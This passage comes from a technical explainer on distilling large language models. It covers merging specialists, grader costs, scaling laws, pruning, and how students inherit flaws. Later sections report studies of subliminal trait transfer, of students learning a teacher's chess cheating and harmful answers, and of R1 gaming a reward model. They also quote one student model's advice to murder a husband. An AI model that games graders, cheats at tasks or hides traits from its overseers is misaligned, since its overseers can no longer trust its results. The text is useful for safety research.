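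The Qwen team also concluded from the 64-attempt scores that distillation taught the student to solve new problems, while RL only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Those scores are weak evidence, because the rise from 90.0% to 93.3% amounts to one of the competition's 30 problems. The rise on AIME 2025 is the same size. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) provides better evidence. It found that one of DeepSeek's distilled models could solve problems its base model could not, while models trained with RL solved only problems their base models could already solve.

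Both comparisons involve a small student and a much stronger teacher, the situation most favourable to distillation. They don't show that a company can do without RL, since R1 got much of its own skill from RL. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

### Merging specialists into one model

In 2026 several developers began using distillation to combine models of the same size, because RL in one subject tends to damage a model's skills in another. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls this a see-saw effect. To avoid it, developers make several copies of a model, train each with RL in its own subject, and then use the copies as teachers for one student through on-policy distillation. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that these teachers are usually no larger than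 the student and know more only about their own subject.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives the clearest results. Its teachers included RL specialists, a fine-tuned model and, for some subjects, the student's own earlier version:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
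| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student matched or beat its best teacher on eight of the 12 benchmarks Xiaomi reported. But Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every subject is too strong. On web research, the student closed only about a third of the gap with its best teacher, and its creative writing got worse. A company using this method should compare the student with each specialist separately, because an average over all 12 would hide both failures.

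DeepSeek replaced a stage of RL on mixed subjects with this kind of merging for its V4 models. Its loss is a weighted sum of the reverse KL divergences from more than ten teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describe variants that send each prompt or answer to a single teacher.

| Model | Teachers | What the teacher scores | Other choices |
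|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | Whole vocabulary | Loads teachers from central storage when needed |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve | Whole vocabulary | Keeps one model on the GPUs and swaps teachers in |
| Motif 3 | Seven | Only the token written | One answer per prompt, 512 answers per batch, no rewards |
| Beam | Two | Whole vocabulary | One teacher for reasoning and agent work, one for safety and conversation |

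Sending each prompt to only one teacher keeps the compute needed for scoring the same regardless of the number of teachers. But the company has to decide in advance which subject each prompt belongs to, and a request to write secure code for a medical website could reasonably go to several teachers.

MiMo-V2-Flash also adds a reward for the final result to the teacher's score for each token:

score = log(teacher's probability / student's probability) + α × reward advantage

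The last term is positive if the answer did better than the student's other attempts and negative if it did worse. A student trained only to copy its teachers gets little training signal for surpassing them. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the same addition in the later MiMo-V2.5 as a way to overcome this limit.

The evidence is mixed on whether this elaborate procedure is necessary. Specialists that share a base model can also be merged by averaging their parameters, which requires no training. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which averaging recovered most of the gains and well-tuned training on teacher text matched the on-policy method. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes averaging as less reliable for large language models and uses it only to give the student a better start. Since averaging takes so little compute, a company should try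 it first and distil only if the averaged model falls clearly short of the specialists.

### A model as its own teacher

The teacher can also be the same model with some advantage. Hugging Face describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained Composer 2.5 this way. Cursor put a hint about the desired behaviour in the model's prompt and used the hinted model to teach the same model without the hint. After training, the model behaves as if it had the hint, so users don't pay to process the hint with every request. This method can only teach behaviour that a hint can produce, and it teaches bad behaviour just as efficiently if the hint is bad.

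An earlier version of a model can act as a teacher to restore skills that later training damaged. The developer of GLM-5 ended the model's training with this kind of distillation, Hugging Face reports, and Thinking Machines used it to recover behaviour lost when it fine-tuned a model on new material. According to *Branch and Consolidate*, NVIDIA did something similar for Nemotron 3 Ultra in areas that none of its specialist models covered. The company has to limit the earlier version to prompts where it was better, or the distillation will also undo what later training improved.

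### The teacher as task writer and grader

A large model can improve a student by creating practice tasks for it, rather than answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with answers a computer can check, and people write them slowly. Of the 320,000 agent tasks in MiMo-V2-Flash's training, 230,000 had synthetic prompts. To make a search task, Xiaomi's system started from one subject, added a chain of related facts and obscured the details. The answer is known from the start, and a longer chain makes the question harder.

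Synthetic tasks can be impossible, ambiguous or too easy, so the standard check is to have a model attempt each task several times. A task the model always solves teaches very little, and one it never solves may be broken. Xiaomi filtered its command-line tasks by pass rate for this reason.

The large model can also grade answers. Tests can check code, and a simple rule can check a number, but a rule may reject a correct answer because of its wording. The Qwen team therefore had a 72-billion-parameter model compare some answers with a reference answer. For qualities such as helpfulness, Xiaomi gave its grading model a detailed list of criteria.

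A grader is easier to fool than a test. When DeepSeek trained R1 with a reward model, a separate model that scored how helpful answers were, the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. R1 was learning to produce whatever the reward model scored highly. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. For V4, it dropped the separate reward model and had V4 itself grade answers against written criteria during training, and also trained it to grade better. DeepSeek reports that this works well with few human labels. But a model that grades its own answers may miss its own mistakes, so a company that does this should have people regularly regrade a sample.

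Cost is another reason not to use the strongest model as a grader. Each step of R1's RL used 512 answers, so a stage of 1,700 steps produced about 870,000 answers. If they averaged 8,800 tokens, roughly R1's average on competition mathematics, a grader would have to process 7.7 billion tokens. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, that would cost $38,000, compared with $82,000 for R1's own training run. Lambert thinks the strongest models are too expensive for this role and doubts they would help much, because grading during RL is messy.

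Lambert also thinks distillation matters less to a model's final performance than it used to, since RL now contributes more. That seems right for training on text written by a teacher model, which he mainly has in mind. The specialist recipes are evidence against his view, but they mostly use distillation to collect what the specialists have already learned through RL.

### Which signal suits which situation

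The choice depends mostly on what the student can already do and whether the company has full access to the teacher.

| Situation | Where to start | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The student almost never succeeds, or the company plans several students | Filtered teacher text | Bad reasoning behind correct answers |
| The company has only the teacher's text | Filtered teacher text, then RL where answers can be checked | Drift in long answers |
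| The task is to pick from a short list, as in classification | Soft targets | A temperature that is too high for a small student |
| The student sometimes succeeds but goes wrong in long answers | On-policy distillation with reverse KL | Loss of variety, and poor teacher scores on confused text |
| The student is close to the teacher, and a computer can check answers | RL, or on-policy distillation with a reward added | Answers that fool the grader |
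| Several specialists share one base model | Averaged parameters, then on-policy distillation if needed | Skills that end up well below the specialist's |
| New training has damaged an old skill | An earlier version as teacher | Loss of the new skill |
| A longer prompt already produces the right behaviour | The same model with that prompt as teacher | Behaviour that spreads to the wrong requests |

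A company can find out in a day or so which row applies. It gives the student a few hundred representative prompts, samples 16 answers to each, and has the teacher or an automatic test grade them. If the student fails all 16 on most prompts, it has few successful answers to learn from in on-policy training and needs teacher text first. If it gets some of the 16 right on most prompts, more teacher text will probably help less than feedback on its own answers.

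The company can use the same prompts to decide when to stop distilling. Once the student's score levels off near the teacher's, more distillation mainly adds cost, and the student will improve further only with a reward or a better teacher. If the score levels off well below the teacher's, the student may be too small. The company should also test the student on some prompts from outside the training subjects, because distillation can pass on the teacher's other traits along with the intended skill.

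## Choosing the size of the smaller model and judging whether it pays

A larger student usually performs better but costs more to serve. A company can estimate much of this trade-off before it trains anything. It also has to decide whether to distil, since it could use the same compute to train the small model without a teacher.

### Predicting the student's loss

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, mostly at Apple, on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is the average of −log p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. They then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss, L_S, to within about 1%:

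L_S = L_T + M × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

M = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁)

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S the number of parameters in the student and D_S the number of tokens the student trains on. L₀ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on those tokens. The other letters are positive constants estimated from the experiments.

The last bracket in the first line shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, with diminishing returns. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises M, because it is harder for the student to imitate. With invented numbers, lowering the teacher's loss from 2.4 to 2.2 might raise the second term from 0.30 to 0.42, so the student's loss falls from 2.70 to 2.62. Lowering the teacher's loss further, to 2.0, might raise that term to 0.66, and the student's loss rises again, to 2.66. Researchers call this the capacity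 gap.

The gap depends on both the student's size and how well it can learn. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training the student for longer changes which teacher is best. The evidence for the formula is also limited. Busbridge and colleagues used English web text and soft targets alone, and they predicted loss, which is only loosely related to how useful a model is.

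### When the strongest teacher is the wrong one

The French developer Mistral found a capacity gap in models it released. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compares two teachers for pre-training a 14-billion-parameter student. Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, produced a better student than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, even without counting Medium's higher running cost. In post-training, the stronger teacher was better, so a company may want different teachers for the two stages.

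In on-policy distillation too, a small student can do worse with a larger teacher. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 pairs of Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*. A student with 0.5 billion parameters scored 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. A 14-billion-parameter student kept improving as its teacher grew, from 77.7% to 87.3%. Across the pairs, the gains from a larger teacher stopped once the teacher was about as large as the student.

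Each pair had only one run, so a three-point drop could partly be noise. But *SOD* (2026) reports a similar drop when a 0.6-billion-parameter student was trained with a 14-billion-parameter teacher instead of a 4-billion-parameter one. The drop disappeared when training gave less weight to steps where the teacher's scores were unreliable. At least part of the drop comes from the training method, so a company can reduce it without using a bigger student.

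A later study, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026), challenges the claim that only the teacher's loss matters. Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers of different sizes and training lengths, then used each to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. The teacher's loss predicted how well the student modelled text like its training data, but it was a poor guide to benchmark scores. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens improved the student's scores by 4.3%. After 300 billion tokens the teacher was much better, but it improved the student's scores by only 2.8%. The benchmark results are noisy, so the exact best amount of teacher training is uncertain. Still, a company that picks its teacher by loss alone could easily pick one that improves benchmark scores less than another would.

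The studies also produced different results on whether the student should learn from the real next token as well as the teacher's probabilities. Lu and Liu generally got better results from a mixture of the two, Mistral got better results from the teacher alone, and Busbridge and colleagues found no clear difference. Lu and Liu's results suggest relying less on the teacher when it is weak. Short trial runs with two or three teachers and a few mixtures would settle which teacher and mixture to use for a particular student.

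### Distillation against ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues found that if a teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute. Beyond that amount, which is higher for larger students, ordinary training catches up. If the company has to train a teacher for the sake of one student, ordinary training gives the better student at every budget they considered. Training a teacher is therefore worthwhile only if it has another use, such as serving customers or teaching several students, and a company with a frontier model normally has both uses for it.

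*Gemma 2* (2024), from Google DeepMind, gives an early example of a large gain. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks with ordinary training and 67.7 with targets from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. This comparison leaves out the teacher's compute. At two operations per parameter per token for inference and six for training, labelling the text took slightly more compute than training the student. The combined compute could have trained the student on about 1.1 trillion tokens without a teacher. That probably wouldn't have closed the 7.4-point gap, because small models improve slowly with extra data.

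Lu and Liu's figures are less favourable to distillation once the teacher's compute is counted. With the best 8-billion-parameter teacher, the student's benchmark average would be about 41.8%, up from 40.1%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher on 100 billion tokens scored 41.9% and predicted text better, and it took about a fifth less compute than distilling on 50 billion tokens. In that experiment, the company would have done better to train the small model on more data without a teacher.

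The two results may differ because Gemma 2's student was trained on far more text for its size. Google DeepMind said it aimed to imitate the effect of training on more tokens than were available. Distillation is most attractive when good text is running out, or when one set of labels can be used to train several students.

### A break-even example

Suppose a company has a teacher with 100 billion active parameters, meaning the parameters it uses for each token. The teacher labels 1 trillion tokens of existing text for a student with 10 billion:

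- Labelling takes 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Training the student takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP.
- Each token the student later serves in the teacher's place saves 2 × 10^11 − 2 × 10^10 = 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP.

The company recovers its 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP after serving about 1.4 trillion tokens. If it expects to replace the student within a year, it needs to serve about 4 billion tokens a day to break even. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

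| Change | Tokens served before break-even |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 trillion |
| Two such students share the labels | 0.9 trillion each |
| The student has 30 billion parameters | 2.7 trillion |
| The student trains on 3 trillion tokens | 4.3 trillion |
| The teacher has to redo one answer in five | 1.9 trillion |
| The teacher has to redo half the answers | 3.3 trillion |
| The company must first train the teacher on 10 trillion tokens | 35 trillion |

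Failed answers can change which size is best. If the 10-billion-parameter student fails on half its requests and the 30-billion-parameter one fails on a fifth, the larger student takes 3.8 trillion tokens to break even and the smaller takes 3.3 trillion. But the larger student saves more on each token, and after 6 trillion tokens it has saved more in total. A company with heavy traffic should therefore choose a larger student than a company with light traffic, even if both have the same teacher and the same kinds of request.

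This arithmetic compares the student only with serving the teacher, so it doesn't show that distillation was the best way to make the student. The compute spent on labelling could instead have trained the student on another 3.3 trillion tokens. To justify distillation, the distilled student therefore has to beat an ordinary one trained on 4.3 trillion tokens.

The calculation changes again if the teacher has to write the text. Writing uses chips less efficiently than reading because the chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. Suppose each operation takes five times as much chip time in writing as in reading or training. Serving customers is also mostly writing, so the chip time saved per served token grows fivefold too. The company then breaks even on chip time after serving about 0.3 trillion tokens if the teacher only labels text, and after 1.2 trillion if it writes all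 of it. If the company throws away three of every four answers the teacher writes, it breaks even after 4.5 trillion.

Few companies would need that much teacher text. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would come to about 7 billion tokens at R1's average length on competition mathematics. By the same arithmetic, a company that fine-tuned an existing 10-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would break even after serving about 8 billion tokens, if it kept every answer the teacher generated. For a company that already has a decent small model, compute is a minor consideration, and whether distillation is worthwhile depends on the quality of the student's answers.

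### Shrinking a model in stages

Developers can also make a student by cutting down the teacher. Pruning removes the layers and internal units that contribute least, and distillation then recovers much of the lost performance. To make its Ministral 3 models, Mistral pruned the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 to 14 billion and trained the result on the original model's probabilities. It then pruned that student to 8 billion and trained it again, and repeated the process to reach 3 billion. The three students trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. The Ministral figures exclude the tokens used to train Mistral Small 3.1.

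The students lost much more in some subjects than in others:

| Benchmark | Parent, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

Even the smallest student beat its parent on MATH. Mistral found that an instruction-tuned version of the parent taught mathematics better than the base model in this table, which may explain the result. Factual recall fell steadily as the students got smaller. The 3-billion-parameter model might therefore be good enough for arithmetic or for questions about a document the user supplies, but a poor choice for factual questions it must answer from memory.

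Starting from a pruned model helps. In *SlimQwen*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) pruned a Qwen model from 80 billion parameters (3 billion active) to 23 billion (2 billion active). After distillation on 120 billion tokens, the pruned model averaged 73.5 on eight benchmarks, compared with 61.7 for a model of the same shape that started from random parameters.

The case for pruning in stages is much weaker. Tang and colleagues report that two-stage pruning consistently beat one-stage pruning on the same 400 billion tokens. Their preferred version raised the MMLU score from 75.9 to 77.4 but lowered the score on a reasoning benchmark from 74.0 to 70.7. Averaged over eight benchmarks, one-stage pruning scored 74.95 and the three two-stage versions scored between 75.03 and 75.30. Using finer stages brought no further improvement. A company that wants a single small model can reasonably prune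 once.

Pruning in stages makes more sense for a company that wants several sizes, because the model from each stage can be a product. It can also supply cheap models for experiments. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) pruned a large model to 128 billion parameters, then 59 billion, then 24 billion. The first step took 1 trillion tokens of further training, and each later step took only 200 billion.

Mistral used the mid-sized model only as a starting point for the smallest one and kept the original parent as the teacher throughout, although the capacity gap might suggest letting the mid-sized model teach. *UltraBERT* (2026) does the same when shrinking a text-analysis model from 1.3 billion parameters to 150 million, and cites a finding that the parent teaches better than the intermediate model. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise in which the smallest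 model learns from the parent and the intermediate model in turn. Stages also didn't help when Bao and colleagues passed a skill from a 0.5-billion-parameter model up through three intermediate sizes to a 14-billion one. The result was slightly worse than teaching the largest model directly.

### Training teacher and student together

Labelling data with a very large teacher can take far more compute than training the student on it. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a teacher, Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters and a student, Maverick, with 17 billion. By the usual rule of thumb, labelling a token with Behemoth takes nearly six times as much compute as training Maverick on it.

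Meta reduced the compute needed for labeling by codistillation, in which the student (Maverick) learns from the teacher (Behemoth) while the teacher is still training. Behemoth had to process its training text anyway, and Maverick could use the resulting probabilities as targets. Meta ran Behemoth separately only for text that it added to Maverick's training. In the break-even example, labels that required no extra compute would cut the break-even point from 1.4 trillion tokens to about 0.3 trillion.

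The disadvantage is that an unfinished teacher gives worse targets, especially early on. During training, Meta varied the weights on Behemoth's probabilities and on the real next token, presumably for this reason. It reported substantial improvements in quality. The saving in compute is easy to calculate, but outsiders can't check the effect on quality because Meta published no comparison with a Maverick trained alone or taught by a finished Behemoth.

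### Which models developers have distilled

Developers differ greatly in how much they disclose about distillation.

| Model | What the developer documents | What outsiders have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | The 2B and 9B models learned from a larger model's probabilities; the 27B model did not | Which model taught the 2B |
| Gemma 3 | Post-training used a large instruction-tuned teacher | Which model that was |
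| Gemma 4 | A post-training recipe similar to Gemma 3's | Whether it includes distillation |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Codistillation from Behemoth | How much it helped |
| Ministral 3 | The parent, the teachers and each stage | Very little |

The Gemma 4 entry is an inference by Hugging Face, which assumes that a similar recipe includes some distillation. That is likely, but Google DeepMind's explicit account of Gemma 2 is stronger evidence. Meta's announcement is also less clear about Llama 4 Scout, which is smaller than Maverick. Meta credits Behemoth for both models in the summary but mentions only Maverick in the technical description.

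A developer that says it used distillation didn't necessarily shrink a larger model. DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, learned from same-size specialists of the kind described earlier. When a commercial model has no technical report, outsiders can often judge only from its low price, its high speed and answers that resemble those of a larger model from the same company. A small model trained on the same data without distillation could have all three.

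## Checking what the smaller model has inherited

A student model can match its teacher on benchmarks and still have less knowledge, do worse on unfamiliar problems, or have traits that nobody meant to teach it. The company has to check for both the gaps and the unintended traits.

### Gaps that benchmarks miss

Factual knowledge is the most predictable loss, as with the Ministral 3 students, and small size is only one reason for it. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) compares distillation with ordinary next-token prediction. When a teacher's prediction about a fact is uncertain, it gives the correct token a low probability, so the student gets only a weak training signal for that token. The students' largest deficits were on the facts where the teacher's uncertainty was highest.

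On-policy distillation can teach a procedure without the facts it needs. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a Qwen3-4B student had to look up a series of numbers, using each result in the next step. After training with reverse KL, it laid out every step correctly but got most of the lookups wrong, such as writing 0135 instead of 8135. Training with forward KL and the same teacher fixed the lookups. However, that teacher had never learned to solve problems with branches, and on those the student recalled every fact but treated the branches as a single chain.

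Student models also copy a style of reasoning without the judgement behind it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared how models and people handle easier and harder problems. The correlation with people was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.34 for models distilled from it, and 0.53 for the same models before distillation. The gap between teacher and students is only just statistically significant, but *ReJump* (2025) found something similar. Distilled models explored, checked and overthought more than their base models. This helped on a number puzzle where exploration is useful, but could lower their scores on ordinary mathematics problems.

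*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that student models sometimes reached the right answer, rechecked it unnecessarily and switched to a wrong one. Given the same partial answers, the teacher stayed correct 89–95% of the time. The students had also copied the teacher's overconfidence, which does more harm in a model that knows less, because that model fills the gaps in its knowledge with invented facts. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) recommends training on several teacher answers per question, which reduces this kind of invention.

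A company can miss all of these problems if it only measures how closely the student imitates the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses cases in which the student keeps getting better at imitating the teacher while its error on the real task stops falling.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits that seem unrelated to its training text. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They prompted GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest, without the owl prompt. Students trained this way named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak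 into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

The researchers then used a teacher that gave malicious answers. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still gave more unethical and dangerous answers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from a student model's advice to someone fed up with her husband.

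Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that some references to the traits had survived the filter. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones came with a trait. That is a good answer for numbers, but there are many more ways for a trait to go undetected in prose.

#### The argument from shared starting weights

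Cloud and colleagues also had a theoretical argument, which Brodsky, in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, summarises. If teacher and student start from the same parameters (or weights), even one training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. In simplified form, let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be how much each parameter affects the model's output on number prompts. The trait changes the teacher's number output by JΔ. To imitate that output, the student moves its parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is:

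Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher overall, whatever the training text is about. Suppose a model has two parameters, and increasing each by one unit raises its number output by 1 and 2 respectively. If the owl training changed the parameters by +3 and −1, the output rose by 3 − 2 = 1. The student raises its own output by moving its parameters in the proportion 1 to 2, and the overlap with the teacher's change is 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1. In a different base model, the parameters might affect the output by −1 and 2. A student built on that model would move them in the proportion −1 to 2, and the overlap would be 3 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 = −5, so it would move away from the teacher.

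The argument covers only small changes, and it doesn't predict how much of a trait the student learns. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more specific account for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" works much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the training numbers removed nearly all of the effect. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector didn't change the model's preferences, and students didn't pick up a preference for those animals either.

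#### Limits and replications

The effect is much weaker between different base models. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find some transfer between small models with different starting weights and data order. In 19% of those runs, the student favoured the target animal more than any control student did, and the median gain in that 19% was 0.8 percentage points. When the teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35 points.

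Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's offers less protection in on-policy distillation. When the teacher scored the student's text with its full probabilities, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The teacher's probabilities explain much of this transfer, because they include probabilities for animal names even when no animal appears in the text. In one test between models of different sizes, almost no transfer remained after the researchers removed animal names from the calculation.

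Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer peaked at medium-sized add-ons and vanished when the whole model was trained. But when Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate for each size in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the peak disappeared. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its parameters trained did so 3% of the time. Training the whole model needed orders of magnitude more data to show the effect. "Artifact" therefore seems too strong, especially for a company that distils on far more text than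 these experiments used.

Nief and colleagues' other finding has held up better. They trained a student model with Qwen's standard system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The student named wolves 50% of the time with that prompt and 13% of the time with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9%.

More serious traits can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat at a computer chess task and trained students on number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its students did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for other prompts. Some of these experiments used unusual settings that strengthen the effect,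 and the researchers don't know how much of it would appear in commercial training.

### How a flaw in the strongest model could spread

Suppose the company's best internal model has a flaw that nobody has noticed. The most relevant experiment is Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B teachers to give harmful answers, then used them to teach fresh copies of the model on harmless prompts. For the two methods that use the teacher's text, they also filtered out any harmful answers that remained. The teachers gave harmful answers to 83.3% of test prompts and the original model to 6.7%. The students' rates were:

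| What the student learned from | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's probabilities for that text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The general prompts asked for things like advice, so some bad advice may have passed the filter. That is much less likely with mathematics, but the rate there was still about four times the original model's. Even training on the correct solutions supplied with the mathematics problems gave a rate of 21.8% when the flawed teacher provided the probabilities. In a test with a Qwen model, removing harmful answers from the student's own writing before each update didn't help either. Cleaning the text is therefore not enough if a flawed teacher provides the training signal.

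Hidden transfer is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. This often happens, for example when developers merge specialists into one model or use an earlier version as a teacher. A small model that was pre-trained separately is less exposed. A pruned student starts from its parent's weights, so its exposure is probably somewhere in between.

A flawed model can pass on its flaw by grading training data, even if it writes none of that data. Feng and colleagues describe a method that takes pairs of better and worse answers from an existing data set and keeps the pairs that a biased model scores as most favourable to its bias. Student models trained on these pairs pick up the bias, in some cases even when they come from another model family. An ordinary grader's bias would probably have a weaker effect, because this method selects for the bias deliberately. But a company that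 uses one model to filter all its data should expect the models trained on that data to pick up some of the filtering model's preferences.

A reward passes on a flaw more directly, because RL strengthens whatever the grader scores highly. Code is the least studied way to pass on a flaw. A data filter or safety test written by a flawed model could let bad examples through to all later models, regardless of their starting weights.

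| Route | Models at risk | Test most likely to show the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Mainly those that share the teacher's base model | Train a second student on another teacher's text |
| Probabilities and scores | The same, and to some extent other models | Repeat a short run with another teacher |
| Grading and filtering | Any model trained on the selected data | Have people and an unrelated model regrade a sample |
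| Reward | Any model trained with it | Check whether people's ratings rise along with the reward |
| Code | Any model built with it | Plant known bad examples and confirm that the code catches them |

A mild flaw in the teacher may not show up in the student at all. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests and trained students only on their answers to harmless ones. A Llama-2 teacher that complied with 45% of harmful requests produced a student that complied with 5%. The student's rate reached 25% only when the teacher's was 94%. Finding no flaw in the student is therefore weak evidence that the teacher has none, so the company has to test both.

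### Whether safety training survives

Distillation can damage a student's safety training even when nothing is wrong with the teacher. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used distillation to train three small models that already refused most harmful requests, using only harmless instructions. The Llama student's compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from 12% to 40%, and the Gemma student's compliance with another set rose from 16% to 51%.

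The teacher doesn't explain all of this. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions raised the Gemma figure to 53%, so almost any further training might have done the damage. For Llama, fine-tuning raised the figure only to 22.5%, which suggests that distillation made things worse. The format also mattered. When the researchers left out the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation, Gemma's compliance rose only to 19%, but the student also improved less at following instructions.

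A student doesn't reliably inherit a safe teacher's restraint either. *DART* (2026) describes a student that learned its teacher's reasoning but not the limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students remained less safe than their teachers even after distillation aimed at safety, and traced unsafe answers to the students' original base models. The losses can also differ by type of harm. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models produced toxic text slightly more often than ordinary instruction-tuned models (20.3% compared with 17.7%) but agreed with stereotypes about twice as often.

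Safety can transfer well when the company trains for it. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly all requests, but its students learned to refuse only harmful ones. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, a well-behaved teacher brought harmful students back close to the original model's level, even on prompts that had nothing to do with safety. A company that finds a flaw in a student may therefore be able to fix it without starting again, if it has a teacher without that flaw.

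### Removing knowledge through distillation

Losing capabilities in distillation is sometimes useful. A developer may, for example, want a model that lacks knowledge that helps people build weapons. Unlearning methods train a model to stop showing such knowledge, but a few steps of further training usually bring it back, presumably because much of it is still in the parameters. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a student with random starting parameters to imitate a model that had already been through unlearning. The student learned the desired behaviour but not the unwanted capabilities.

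Starting from random parameters means relearning everything, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, which takes less compute. It adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model, which damages what the copy has learned, and then distils the unlearned model into it. This also made unlearning harder to reverse on a benchmark of dangerous knowledge. The noise may weaken subliminal transfer too, since the two models no longer start from quite the same parameters, but that would need a separate test.

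### A checking procedure

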